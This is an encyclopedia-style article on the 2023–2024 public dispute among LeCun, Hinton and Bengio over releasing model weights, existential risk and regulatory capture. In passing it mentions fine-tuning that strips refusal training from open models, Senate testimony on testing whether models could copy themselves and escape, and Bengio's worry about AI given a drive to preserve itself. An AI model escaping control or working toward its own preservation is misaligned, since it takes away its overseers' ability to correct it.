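# The 2023–2024 dispute between Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio over open-source AI

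## The three scientists and the question of releasing model weights

In 2023 and 2024 Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio argued in public over whether companies should let anyone download their most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. The three computer scientists had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for the research behind those models, and journalists often called them the "godfathers of AI". LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, which owns Facebook, defended open release. Hinton and Bengio thought it was too dangerous for the most powerful models.

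The dispute was also about whether AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent loss on a comparable scale. This question often came up together with that of releasing model weights, and both reached a wide public in the same few months of 2023. Two releases by Meta made open weights a practical matter, while two open letters and a resignation brought existential risk into the newspapers.

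### Three careers in deep learning

The three men won the award for their work on deep learning, a way of getting a computer to do a task without writing out the rules. Engineers build an artificial neural network, a program made of layers of simple computing units, and adjust it using many examples until its answers are right. According to ACM (2019), the association that gives the prize, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio were among a small group who still believed in this approach in the early 2000s, and their colleagues were sceptical at first. By 2019 deep learning dominated the field. Google funded the $1 million prize.

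Hinton, the oldest of the three, published a paper on backpropagation in 1986 with David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams. Most neural networks still learn by this procedure. In 2012 he and two students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, almost halved the error rate in ImageNet, a prominent contest in recognising objects in photographs. Google bought the small company they had founded, and from 2013 Hinton divided his time between Google and the University of Toronto.

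LeCun worked under Hinton in Toronto for a year in the late 1980s. There and at Bell Labs, AT&T's research arm, he developed convolutional networks, which are well suited to images, and trained one to read handwritten digits. He and Bengio worked together at Bell Labs from the early 1990s. Bengio's most influential paper, from 2000, showed how a network could represent each word as a list of numbers that captures some of its meaning, and later systems for translation and question answering built on the idea. In Facebook AI's *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, LeCun said of neural networks for language that Bengio "pioneered those models", though some two decades after the 2000 paper the two were arguing over who should have access to them.

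At the start of 2023, LeCun was a vice-president and chief AI scientist at Meta, where he stayed until late 2025, and a professor at New York University. Bengio was a professor at the University of Montreal and scientific director of Mila, the Quebec AI institute he had founded. Hinton was a vice-president at Google until he resigned in May 2023. He then worked independently and held an emeritus title at the University of Toronto. The three had long been close colleagues. Hinton had started a research programme on learning in machines and brains at CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, and LeCun and Bengio had later directed the programme together.

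### What weights are, and what it means to hold them

Every connection between two units in a neural network has a number called its weight. A unit multiplies each number it receives by the weight on that connection, adds up the results, applies one more simple operation and passes the outcome to the next layer. Changing the weights changes what the network computes.

Before training, the weights are more or less random. The computer runs an example through the network and measures the error, E, between the output and the right answer. Backpropagation then gives, for each weight w, the rate at which E would change if w were slightly larger. The computer moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error:

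w → w − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η sets the size of the step. Training a large model repeats this step many times. Meta trained LLaMA, a family of language models it announced in February 2023, to predict the next word in a text. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, nearly all of them weights, and Meta trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

Training produces a very long list of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the weights also needs the network's layout and a program to run it, but these are short by comparison and often public. Training the model is expensive, but copying it costs almost nothing. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the largest LLaMA model takes up about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model can also be cheap. In *Introducing LLaMA*, the programmer Simon Willison highlighted a passage in Meta's technical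 paper reporting that the 13-billion-weight version beat GPT-3, an OpenAI model ten times its size, on most benchmarks and could run on a single graphics processor.

Most people in 2023 met AI through closed models, notably OpenAI's ChatGPT. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's computers, and outsiders can use the model only through the developer's own service. This lets the developer record requests, refuse some of them, close accounts, and correct a fault in the model for every user at once.

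An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, even if the developer releases nothing else. Users can run the model on their own hardware, where the developer does not see what they ask. They can also study its internal workings, share copies, and fine-tune it, which means training it further to change its behavior, at a small fraction of the cost of the original training. Fine-tuning can add a specialist vocabulary, but it can also weaken behavior the developer trained in, such as refusing certain requests. Some companies sell fine-tuning of their closed models but keep the altered weights. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a better version later but cannot recall the copies already in circulation, so people can keep using the old one.

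### The LLaMA leak and Llama 2

Meta at first restricted access to LLaMA. In *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), posted on 24 February, it offered the models under a noncommercial licence and said it would decide case by case which researchers would get them, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". A week later, on Friday 3 March, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks. One person even filed a request on Meta's public code page to have the link added there.

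The leak made LLaMA the most powerful language model the public could download, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Meta said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and stood by its release strategy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", since law-abiding members of the public still had no access but anyone with bad intentions did.

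*Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, made much the same observation but drew the opposite conclusion, that openness brings more benefit overall. It cited Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that Stanford University researchers had fine-tuned to follow instructions. The Stanford team withheld Alpaca's weights while it discussed the matter with Meta, but people using the leaked copies of LLaMA did not have to do the same. Neither conclusion had much evidence behind it yet. The leak did show that a developer could lose control of a model's weights within days and then do little about it.

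Meta received more than 100,000 requests for access to the first LLaMA, and dropped the application process for researchers with the next version. On 18 July 2023 Meta (2023) announced Llama 2, "free for research and commercial use", and included the weights of the basic model and of versions fine-tuned for conversation. Microsoft was the preferred partner and offered the model through its cloud service. Meta also published a policy that ruled out certain uses, and reported that its staff and outside testers had tried before release to provoke the conversational versions into bad behaviour.

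Meta called Llama 2 "open source", a phrase used loosely in the dispute but with a fairly strict meaning in software. The Open Source Initiative, a non-profit that maintains the standard definition, requires among other things that a licence not discriminate against any group of people or any field of use. The Llama 2 licence required companies with 700 million or more monthly users to ask Meta for permission. Fortune (2023) noted that this appeared to shut out Snapchat, a competitor of Meta's with about 750 million. The licence also barred users from using the model to train other language models, as Tech Newsday's *Meta’s Llama 2 license falls short of open source definition* (2023) pointed out. The Open Source Initiative's *Meta’s LLaMa license is not Open Source* welcomed the release but said that Meta was confusing open source with "resources available to some users under some conditions",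 and asked the company to correct its description.

A harder question was what "open source" could mean for a model. Programmers can read and change ordinary source code directly, but weights are numbers produced by training, and nobody can tell from them alone what data was used. Under the Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition of open-source AI, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must also release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Llama 2's licence alone disqualifies it. Meta kept calling later versions open source, and the Open Source Initiative's *Meta's LLaMa license is still not Open Source* urged readers to press Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, and LeCun to change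 the terms.

In their arguments, LeCun, Hinton and Bengio mostly used "open source" to mean open-weight. This looser usage affects how their comparisons with the good record of open-source software come across, because anyone can read that software's source code.

### Existential risk becomes a public question

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, is dated 22 March, less than three weeks after the leak. OpenAI had released GPT-4, its strongest model to date, the week before. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly. They said they did not want to halt AI development in general. The closest they came to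 discussing the release of weights was a request for watermarking systems that would help, among other uses, "to track model leaks". More than 31,000 people eventually signed, but no pause followed.

Bengio signed the open letter on giant AI systems on 29 March, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. In Mila's *Statement from Yoshua Bengio after signing open letter on giant AI systems*, he cited an "unexpected acceleration" in the field and said that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. LeCun did not sign, and wrote on Twitter that he disagreed with the letter's premise. Hinton did not sign either, because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned, as AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* reported.

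Hinton's resignation became public on 1 May 2023, through an interview with the *New York Times*. Hinton, then 75, said that part of him now regretted his life's work. He had long assumed that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but GPT-4 and similar models had changed his mind. His immediate worry was a flood of fake images and text. In the longer term, he feared systems that write and run their own code and act in ways nobody intended. Fortune (2023) also quoted him as saying it was hard to see how anyone could "prevent the bad actors from using it for bad things". He would later make a similar objection to open weights.

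Hinton denied suggestions in some coverage that he had left Google in protest, and DW quoted him as saying the company had "acted very responsibly". He wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider the effect on his employer. He also told the BBC, in *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, that age had played a part: "I'm 75, so it's time to retire." He no longer worked for an AI company when the argument over motives began.

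The three men had not yet split into two clear camps. LeCun told *MIT Technology Review* that he completely disagreed with the idea that machines would dominate humans simply because they were smarter. AI Business described Bengio at the time as more neutral. He said that he had seen no solid argument against risks on the scale Hinton had in mind, but warned that "excessive fear can be paralyzing".

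On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, with Hinton and Bengio at the head of the list of signatories. The one-sentence statement says that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers kept it short so that people who disagreed about a great deal else could still sign it. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, three of the leading developers of closed models, also signed. In the *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the organisers counted three Turing Award winners among the signatories, the third being the cryptographer Martin Hellman. LeCun did not sign, and the press release listed no executives from Meta.

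LeCun had thus signed neither document, Hinton only the second, and Bengio both. These signatures alone do not show their positions on open release. The statement contains nothing about how companies should distribute their models, and its signatories included Emad Mostaque, chief executive of Stability AI, a company best known for an image generator whose weights anyone could download.

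## What they said to each other in 2023

The three men began to answer one another directly in 2023. Bengio and LeCun debated on stage in Toronto in June and argued again in October in the comments on a Facebook post. Hinton and LeCun argued on X (formerly Twitter) at the end of October, in the week of the British government's AI Safety Summit.

LeCun had been mocking the warnings since the spring. On 2 April, in a post reproduced by the news site DailyAI, he wrote that people were "hyperventilating about AI risk" only because of the myth of a "hard take-off", the idea that humanity is doomed the minute someone turns on a superintelligent system. At a press event in Paris on 13 June, he called the idea of a grave threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous", as Fortune (2023) reported. He said there was "no question" that machines would eventually outsmart people, but he thought this was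 many years away and expected the machines to sit in a data centre with an off switch. He also said that "you just don't build" a system if it turns out to be unsafe.

### The Munk Debate, June 2023

Nine days later, on 22 June, LeCun and Bengio faced each other before a sold-out audience at Roy Thomson Hall in Toronto. The event was part of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which two teams debate a motion and the audience votes before and after. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the motion as "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat." According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* (2023), Bengio argued for it with Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter in March. LeCun argued against it with Melanie Mitchell,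 a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute.

Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal, followed by about 40 minutes of open discussion and then closing statements. Karl von Wendt (2023), who supported the motion, summarized their positions in detail in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* and warned readers that he was "heavily biased". Bengio said that he had long believed superhuman AI to be far off, but after ChatGPT and GPT-4 he thought it could arrive in 5 to 20 years. Tegmark put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

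LeCun compared the risk to that of an asteroid wiping out humanity, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. LeCun agreed that superhuman AI was possible, though important elements were still missing, and said people would make it docile and would not build an unsafe version. If criminals or hostile states used AI to do harm, he said, "the good guys" would have better AI. He also said AI development should be open source, although the motion did not mention releasing models. His partner, Mitchell, disagreed with him on a basic point, since she expected AI to remain below human level for a long time. She called the fears ungrounded speculation and said they distracted from existing harms.

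LeCun later recalled on X that he had asked Tegmark why he was not worried that "some students in your nuclear physics class could be baby Hitlers". The question of who should have dangerous knowledge therefore came up in June, some months before the better-known exchange about nuclear weapons.

Von Wendt's summary gave 10% to 50% as Bengio's estimate of existential risk. Bengio corrected this in the comments, explaining that the range was for superhuman AI and came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop, most of whom had little or no exposure to work on AI safety.

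Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion, which Bengio and Tegmark argued for, and 33% opposed it. 92% said they were prepared to change their minds. The voting system broke down at the end of the evening, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. The video of the debate ended with figures of 61% to 39%, but the organisers later posted a final result of 64% to 36%. Munk Debates counts this three-point swing as a win for LeCun and Mitchell. As von Wendt noted, nobody outside the organisation knew how many people had answered the email, so the change could have been chance.

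Bengio and LeCun also testified at separate US Senate hearings that year, Bengio before a Judiciary subcommittee in July and LeCun before the Intelligence Committee in September.

### The Facebook thread, October 2023

LeCun seems to have enjoyed these arguments. In an interview in RSIP Vision's *ICCV Daily 2023* (2023), a newsletter for a computer vision conference in early October, he mentioned his public debates with Bengio and said that discussing AI's risks in public had improved his case. He said people on social media had asked questions that he "didn't know people were asking themselves".

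That month, in a post on Facebook and X, LeCun called on "the heretofore silent majority of AI scientists and engineers" to speak up. He described them as those who did not believe in AI extinction scenarios, or who believed that people had agency in making AI "powerful, reliable, and safe", and who thought open-source platforms were the best way to do so. Because he mixed "or" and "and", it is not quite clear whether he included those who dismissed extinction but disliked open release. VentureBeat counted more than 150 comments on Facebook over the weekend, many from well-known researchers.

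Bengio replied there with three numbered points, one for each part of the call.

Bengio wrote that extinction scenarios were a matter of prudence and that nobody needed to "believe" in any particular one. He said that no one, including LeCun, had given him a "rational and credible argument" that people would be safe with powerful AI systems whose goals differed from their own, and that researchers did not yet know how to design systems without that problem. Even a technical solution, he argued, would leave a political problem. He mentioned Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), as one of those who seemed to want humanity to welcome its future overlords, and said such people might deliberately give an AI system the drive to preserve itself. Society would also have to prevent grave misuse and an excessive concentration of power.

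He accepted LeCun's second point, that people have agency, but said they were using it badly. He estimated that the world was investing 50 to 100 times more in making AI capable than in safety and governance. Industry, governments and universities would all have to spend much more on safety and governance, he said. He told LeCun, "Please realize what you are doing," and said that "denying the risks" would not help.

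Bengio's third point was that, although he had supported open source all his adult life, other values counted too. He argued that future systems would be more powerful and therefore more dangerous in the wrong hands, and that open-sourcing them "would be like giving dangerous weapons to everyone". He likened LeCun's position to the libertarian view that everyone should be free to own a machine gun, a view he recalled LeCun disagreeing with. He wrote that governments do not let just anyone build nuclear bombs, handle dangerous pathogens or fly passenger jets. All his examples of danger from release concerned future systems, and he did not say in the reply that Meta should have withheld Llama 2.

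LeCun answered that researchers should work on designing safe systems instead of imagining catastrophes. He disputed the spending figures because he thought a great deal of money was already going into making AI safe and reliable. He also rejected the comparison with weapons, saying that developers design AI to enhance human intelligence, not to cause harm.

Jason Eisner, a professor at Johns Hopkins University and a research director at Microsoft, then sided with Bengio and defended the comparison. Bengio agreed, writing, according to VentureBeat, that nobody could reduce the risk to zero but that restricting access to powerful systems would limit the harm. Neither LeCun nor Bengio had given way when the thread ended. The Peak's *The Godfathers of AI can't agree on how dangerous it is* presented the exchange to Canadian readers as a rare intelligent debate in a Facebook comments section.

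### Before the summit

In an interview with the *Financial Times* later in October, LeCun warned that rules on AI research and development could lead to regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it governs instead of the public. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he attributed the demand for such rules to a "superiority complex" among leading technology companies, which claimed that only they could be trusted to develop AI safely. He called this "incredibly arrogant".

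Hinton and Bengio had meanwhile joined 22 other academics and experts in writing a paper on managing AI risks. They proposed that companies and governments spend a third of their AI research and development budgets on safety, which would have greatly reduced the imbalance Bengio complained of on Facebook. Hinton announced the paper on X in late October. He wrote that companies planned to train models with 100 times more computation than the current best within 18 months, and that there was "essentially no regulation" of what the companies could do with them.

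LeCun replied that more computation would not produce the machines Hinton feared. Systems built like current language models, which write their answers one piece at a time, might become "highly knowledgeable" but would "still be dumb". According to Turing Post's summary in *FOD#26*, he argued that they would remain unable to reason, invent or understand the physical world. He wanted researchers to move to "objective-driven" systems that would pursue goals set by people and stay within fixed guardrails. He and Hinton disagreed about what the next models would be able to do, as well as about whether to release them.

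### Four days on X, 29 October to 1 November

Tegmark challenged LeCun on Sunday 29 October, three days before the summit opened, writing that he would "love to hear you make arguments rather than acronyms". He thanked Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, for realising that "snark and corporate lobbying alone" could not refute the arguments for existential risk. He attributed those arguments to Alan Turing, Hinton, Bengio and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, among others. He also named the company leaders Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

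In a long reply the same day, LeCun applied the phrase about lobbying to Altman, Hassabis and Amodei. He wrote that they were "the ones doing massive corporate lobbying at the moment" and were attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry". Tegmark, Hinton and Bengio, he wrote, were "giving ammunition" to people who wanted a ban on open AI research and development. If the scientists' "fear-mongering campaigns" succeeded, he argued, "a small number of companies will control AI", which he said both he and Tegmark would consider a catastrophe.

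LeCun also answered the complaint that he offered no arguments. He wrote that he had made "lots of arguments" that the doomsday scenarios were preposterous. AI was not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", he wrote in the post, which Tangermann quoted in *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. Particular people whom he and Tegmark knew were building it, and they could choose to build "the Right Things". He argued that calling for regulation of research and development implied that these people were incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil. He added that most academics supported open research, and named Hinton, Bengio and Russell as exceptions, according to The Decoder's *Meta-AI chief Yann LeCun fears bleak AI future*.

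LeCun wrote that without open-source AI, a few companies from the American West Coast and China would control people's "entire digital diet", with consequences for democracy and cultural diversity. "This is what keeps me up at night," he wrote. A few days earlier, Bengio had said in Canada's *Globe and Mail* that the major risks of AI kept him up at night when he thought of his grandson.

In a further exchange with Tegmark, LeCun pointed out on X that Jaan Tallinn, the billionaire co-founder of Skype, "bankrolled" Tegmark's institute and several other organisations concerned with existential risk. Tegmark asked again why LeCun thought AI would not kill everyone and, by LeCun's account, said that this question was unrelated to the one about open-source AI. LeCun disagreed because he thought fear of extinction would lead governments to ban open models.

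On 30 October the *Australian Financial Review* published an interview with Andrew Ng under a headline saying that big tech was "lying" about the danger of human extinction from AI. Ng was one of the best-known figures in the field after the three laureates. He had co-founded Google's deep learning team, Google Brain, and later became chief scientist for AI at the Chinese company Baidu. He had also taught Altman at Stanford (SiliconANGLE, *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction*, 2023).

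Ng told the newspaper that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source". He said they were therefore "creating fear of AI leading to human extinction", and that lobbyists had used that fear to argue for laws that would badly damage the open-source community. Business Insider's *AI's most famous leaders are in a huge fight* (2023) noted that he named nobody. The harsher word "lying" came from the headline and the coverage, and does not appear in the remarks that Business Insider quoted. A second Business Insider report, *Google Brain cofounder says Big Tech companies are inflating fears* (2023), still had the word in its summary but not in its headline. Ng repeated the complaint on 31 October in his newsletter, *The Batch*, writing that his "greatest fear for the future of AI" was that overhyped risks would let lobbyists win rules that suppressed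 open source.

Hinton took Ng's claim as an accusation against everyone who warned of extinction. On 31 October, he wrote on X that Ng was claiming the idea that AI could cause human extinction "is a big-tech conspiracy". He cited his own departure from Google as evidence against this: "I left Google so that I could speak freely about the existential threat."

LeCun replied to Hinton the same day and did not dispute his reasons for leaving Google. He wrote that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" people who want to put AI research and development "under lock and key". He argued that those people would protect their business by banning open research, open-source code and open-access models, and that this would "inevitably lead to bad outcomes in the medium term".

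**Skynet and nuclear weapons.** Hinton and LeCun had another exchange that day, which was shorter and more sarcastic. Shortly before it, LeCun had posted that since many AI doom scenarios sounded like science fiction, he wanted to ask whether Skynet could have taken over if it "had been open source". Skynet is the military computer network in the *Terminator* films that turns on its makers and tries to exterminate humanity. LeCun didn't answer his own question, but he presumably thought the answer was no. He had argued in Toronto that the good guys would have the better AI, and if Skynet had been open source, anyone could have examined it or run a copy to fight it.

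Hinton wrote, "Let's open source nuclear weapons too to make them safer." He added that the good guys, meaning "us", would never be outgunned, "so it should all be OK". He was mocking the claim that defenders stay ahead when everyone has the same technology. Benzinga's *'Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too'* reported the post as a response to the Skynet remark.

LeCun replied that he failed to see the relevance of the analogy. "AI is designed to make humanity smarter, not wipe out entire cities," he wrote. Earlier in October, he had given much the same answer to another user who was tired of the comparison, saying that nuclear weapons destroy complexity while AI increases it. Neither man continued the exchange in these posts.

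On 1 November LeCun said that regulating products was fine, and that it was necessary for life-critical uses such as driving assistance. "What we are opposed to is regulating AI research and development," he wrote, particularly through "arbitrary limits on computation levels". Despite the charge of regulatory capture, neither LeCun nor Ng opposed all regulation.

### What LeCun alleged, and of whom

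In his posts, LeCun made two different accusations that press reports sometimes conflated. He accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of lobbying to shape regulation in their companies' favour. He accused Hinton and Bengio of giving the lobbyists ammunition, though in his reply to Hinton he called their help inadvertent. By his account, neither Hinton nor Bengio was acting for a company or for money.

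Business Insider's *The 'stakes are too high' to ignore extinction risks of AI* (2023) reported that LeCun had accused prominent AI founders of "fear-mongering" to gain control over the technology. In the post, however, he wrote to Tegmark of "your fear-mongering campaigns" directly after the sentence naming Hinton and Bengio. The accusation therefore applied to the two scientists as well, although he attributed the commercial motive to the companies.

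On 31 October LeCun responded to Ng's remarks with a joke about his own employer: "at least *one* Big Tech company" was open-sourcing its models "and not lying about AI existential risk". Read literally, this implies that the others were lying, but LeCun then wrote, "Lying is a big word that I haven't used." He thought some of the technology leaders were "genuinely worried", but that they were wrong and were exaggerating. VentureBeat quoted him attributing this to an "unwarranted superiority complex", which led them to believe that it was acceptable for them to build powerful AI but not for "the populace", and that superhuman AI was just around the corner. In another post that autumn, he wrote that he knew Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

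Hassabis rejected the accusation in an interview with CNBC. "I pretty much disagree with most of those comments from Yann," he said, and denied that Google DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. As DailyAI reported, he argued that governments should start talking early about regulating superintelligent AI, while also dealing with immediate problems such as misinformation and bias.

LeCun was sometimes less considerate towards his two colleagues than the word "inadvertently" suggests. Around the end of October he shared another user's list of "AI alarmists", which described Hinton as an "ultra-leftist" and a "world-class eccentric" and Bengio as a "hopelessly naive idealist". LeCun wrote that he had "a terrible confession to make" and admitted that he had giggled.

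Bengio answered in an interview with Business Insider on 2 November. He said LeCun and others were denying that there was a problem, "but he doesn't know — nobody knows", and he considered it dangerous to make such claims without strong evidence. He said he and LeCun agreed that human-level AI was plausible within a few years to a few decades, but that with so much uncertainty "the stakes are too high". He also shared some of LeCun's worry about the companies. He called concentration of power "the number two problem" after existential risk, and said governments writing rules should listen to independent voices as well as technology firms.

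### Still friends

The argument resumed on X in late November, just after OpenAI's board dismissed and then reinstated Altman. In *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recounted how Hinton, LeCun, Ng and Tegmark argued over whether deep learning systems understand anything and how governments should regulate AI. Cédric O, a former French minister then working with Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, briefly joined them.

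The three laureates remained on good terms. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website, Bengio wondered how "generally rational colleagues that share humanist values" could disagree so strongly, and called for more humility from everyone, since all of them might be wrong. In the second half of October, between the Facebook thread and the quarrel on X, LeCun posted a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio, captioned "A reminder that people can disagree about important things but still be good friends." Ng later posted a picture of himself at a party for Hinton's retirement from Google.

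## The charge that risk warnings serve regulatory capture

LeCun repeated his October 2023 accusation in 2025, and again in harsher words in November 2026, almost a year after leaving Meta. He holds that talk of catastrophe will frighten governments into adopting rules that only the leading AI companies can cope with. This accusation combines several claims, some supported by good evidence and others by thin evidence.

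### What economists mean by capture

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that as a rule "regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit, contrary to the common assumption that it exists to protect the public. He listed what an industry might want from a government's power to compel people: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitutes for its product, and fixed prices. Subsidies are less attractive than they look because newcomers enter the industry and claim a share, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms.

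One of Stigler's main examples was road haulage. In the early 1930s American states limited the weight of trucks, and Stigler found that the limits tended to be stricter where railway hauls were short, which is where trucks competed best with trains. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the railway. LeCun's charge is similar. An open-weight model is a substitute for a closed company's paid service, and a rule that made open release difficult would protect that company from competition, roughly as the weight limits protected the railways.

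Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that Stigler's evidence allows another reading. States with long rail hauls may have had sparser populations, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people. They add that Stigler never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in the article, and that his theory had trouble explaining why the United States later deregulated airlines and trucking and imposed environmental rules that industry opposed.

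In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture more strictly, as an industry consistently turning regulation away from the public interest and towards its own through its own intent and action. They argue that anyone who alleges capture should give an account of the public interest that others can dispute, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused a good part of that movement. Showing that the industry had a motive or benefited is not enough. They compare this to a murder inquiry in which neighbours heard a man quarrel bitterly with his father days before the father was killed, which makes the son a possible suspect but is not grounds for a conviction.

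Nobody could have met that standard for advanced AI in October 2023, because the United States had hardly any rules on it to capture. LeCun wrote that the companies were attempting capture, so his charge was largely a forecast.

### Three claims inside one accusation

LeCun and those who agreed with him treated three claims as one, though each needs different evidence. The first is that company leaders deliberately exaggerate the danger to get rules that suit them. The second is that sincere scientists help those companies without meaning to. The third is that the resulting rules would favour the leading companies, whatever anyone intended.

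Deliberate exaggeration is the hardest of these to establish because it requires evidence of what people privately believe. LeCun mostly stopped short of alleging it in 2023. His remark that Hinton and Bengio were helping inadvertently resembles an older idea in economics called "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists in the American South supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers profited from the bans. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, casts AI safety advocates as the Baptists, a comparison that leaves open whether the advocates are right about the risks.

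Rules that favour incumbents by accident do not count as capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, though they could damage competition just as much. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) gives two examples from Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory. Large firms can bear the expense of proving a new drug safe and effective far more easily than small innovators can. The American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business. Peltzman accepts that such rules may still do more good than harm.

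LeCun never set the argument out formally, but it seems to need four premises:

1. The leading AI companies seek rules that would burden open models.
2. Public warnings of catastrophe make governments likelier to adopt such rules.
3. The rules would leave a few companies in control of AI.
4. That outcome is worse than the risk the rules would reduce.

All four could be true without anyone lying.

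### What the companies asked for

The best evidence from 2023 that a leading company wanted such rules is Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, two weeks before the statement on extinction appeared. According to the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), he proposed a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain level of capability and could take the licence away. Models would have to pass tests before release, such as one for whether they could copy themselves and escape "into the wild", and independent experts would audit the results. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to plead for regulation.

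A licence of this kind suits a closed model better than an open one. An agency can order a company to switch off its own service, but withdrawing the licence of a model that thousands of people have already downloaded would achieve little. A cautious agency might therefore refuse to license an open model at all.

Altman, however, told Senator Jon Ossoff that a new law should not hold back small companies, researchers or open-source models. He said the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computation used in training, but he would prefer one based on what a model can do, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping to create novel biological agents. He told Senator Peter Welch that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead, although smaller developers would still have to comply with some rules. The protection for open models depended on how capable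 they became, since a threshold set above the open models of 2023 might well have covered their successors.

Regulatory capture had already come up at the Senate hearing. Marcus, who testified beside Altman, listed it among the dangers of a new agency, because heavy burdens could keep out small companies while achieving little else. Senator Josh Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the interests they regulate, and suggested letting people sue AI companies instead. When Senator Cory Booker asked about corporate concentration, Altman replied that relatively few companies would be able to build the most advanced models, which is fairly close to the outcome LeCun accused him of seeking. Altman saw some benefit in having fewer companies to monitor, though he also wanted enough providers for consumers to have a choice.

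Other parts of the hearing fit the charge less well. Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, which weakens the case that he sought personal gain but doesn't change the company's interest in regulation. The incumbents also disagreed about creating a new agency. Christina Montgomery of IBM resisted the idea and wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

Five weeks later, *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) described lobbying in the opposite direction, based on documents that *TIME* magazine had obtained from the European Commission. In September 2022 OpenAI had sent European officials a seven-page paper about the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, then in draft. OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, a label that carried strict duties of transparency and human oversight, and recommended scrapping an amendment that could have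 put systems such as ChatGPT under the same label. The version that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left the amendment out and gave developers of large general models a shorter list of duties. Microsoft and Google had lobbied in the same direction as OpenAI. OpenAI told *TIME* that it had commented at the request of policymakers and supported the EU's goal of safe AI.

OpenAI wrote that paper eight months before Altman testified, so the company may have changed its position in between. But in the month he testified, Altman also told reporters that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the Act, a warning he soon withdrew.

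The AI Act offered the leading companies heavy rules that could have shielded them from competitors, but OpenAI tried to lighten those rules. A defender of LeCun could answer that a company may welcome a licensing system it helps to design while resisting duties that merely cost it money. That is plausible, but it makes the charge hard to test, because asking for regulation and opposing it would then both be signs of capture. Carpenter and Moss use the term "corrosive capture" for cases in which firms get rules weakened, and separate it from the kind Stigler described, in which firms use rules to keep rivals out. OpenAI's conduct in Brussels looks like an attempt at corrosive capture, whereas LeCun was alleging the kind Stigler described. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter judge that industry pressure to reduce regulation is probably now considerably more common than efforts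 to expand it.

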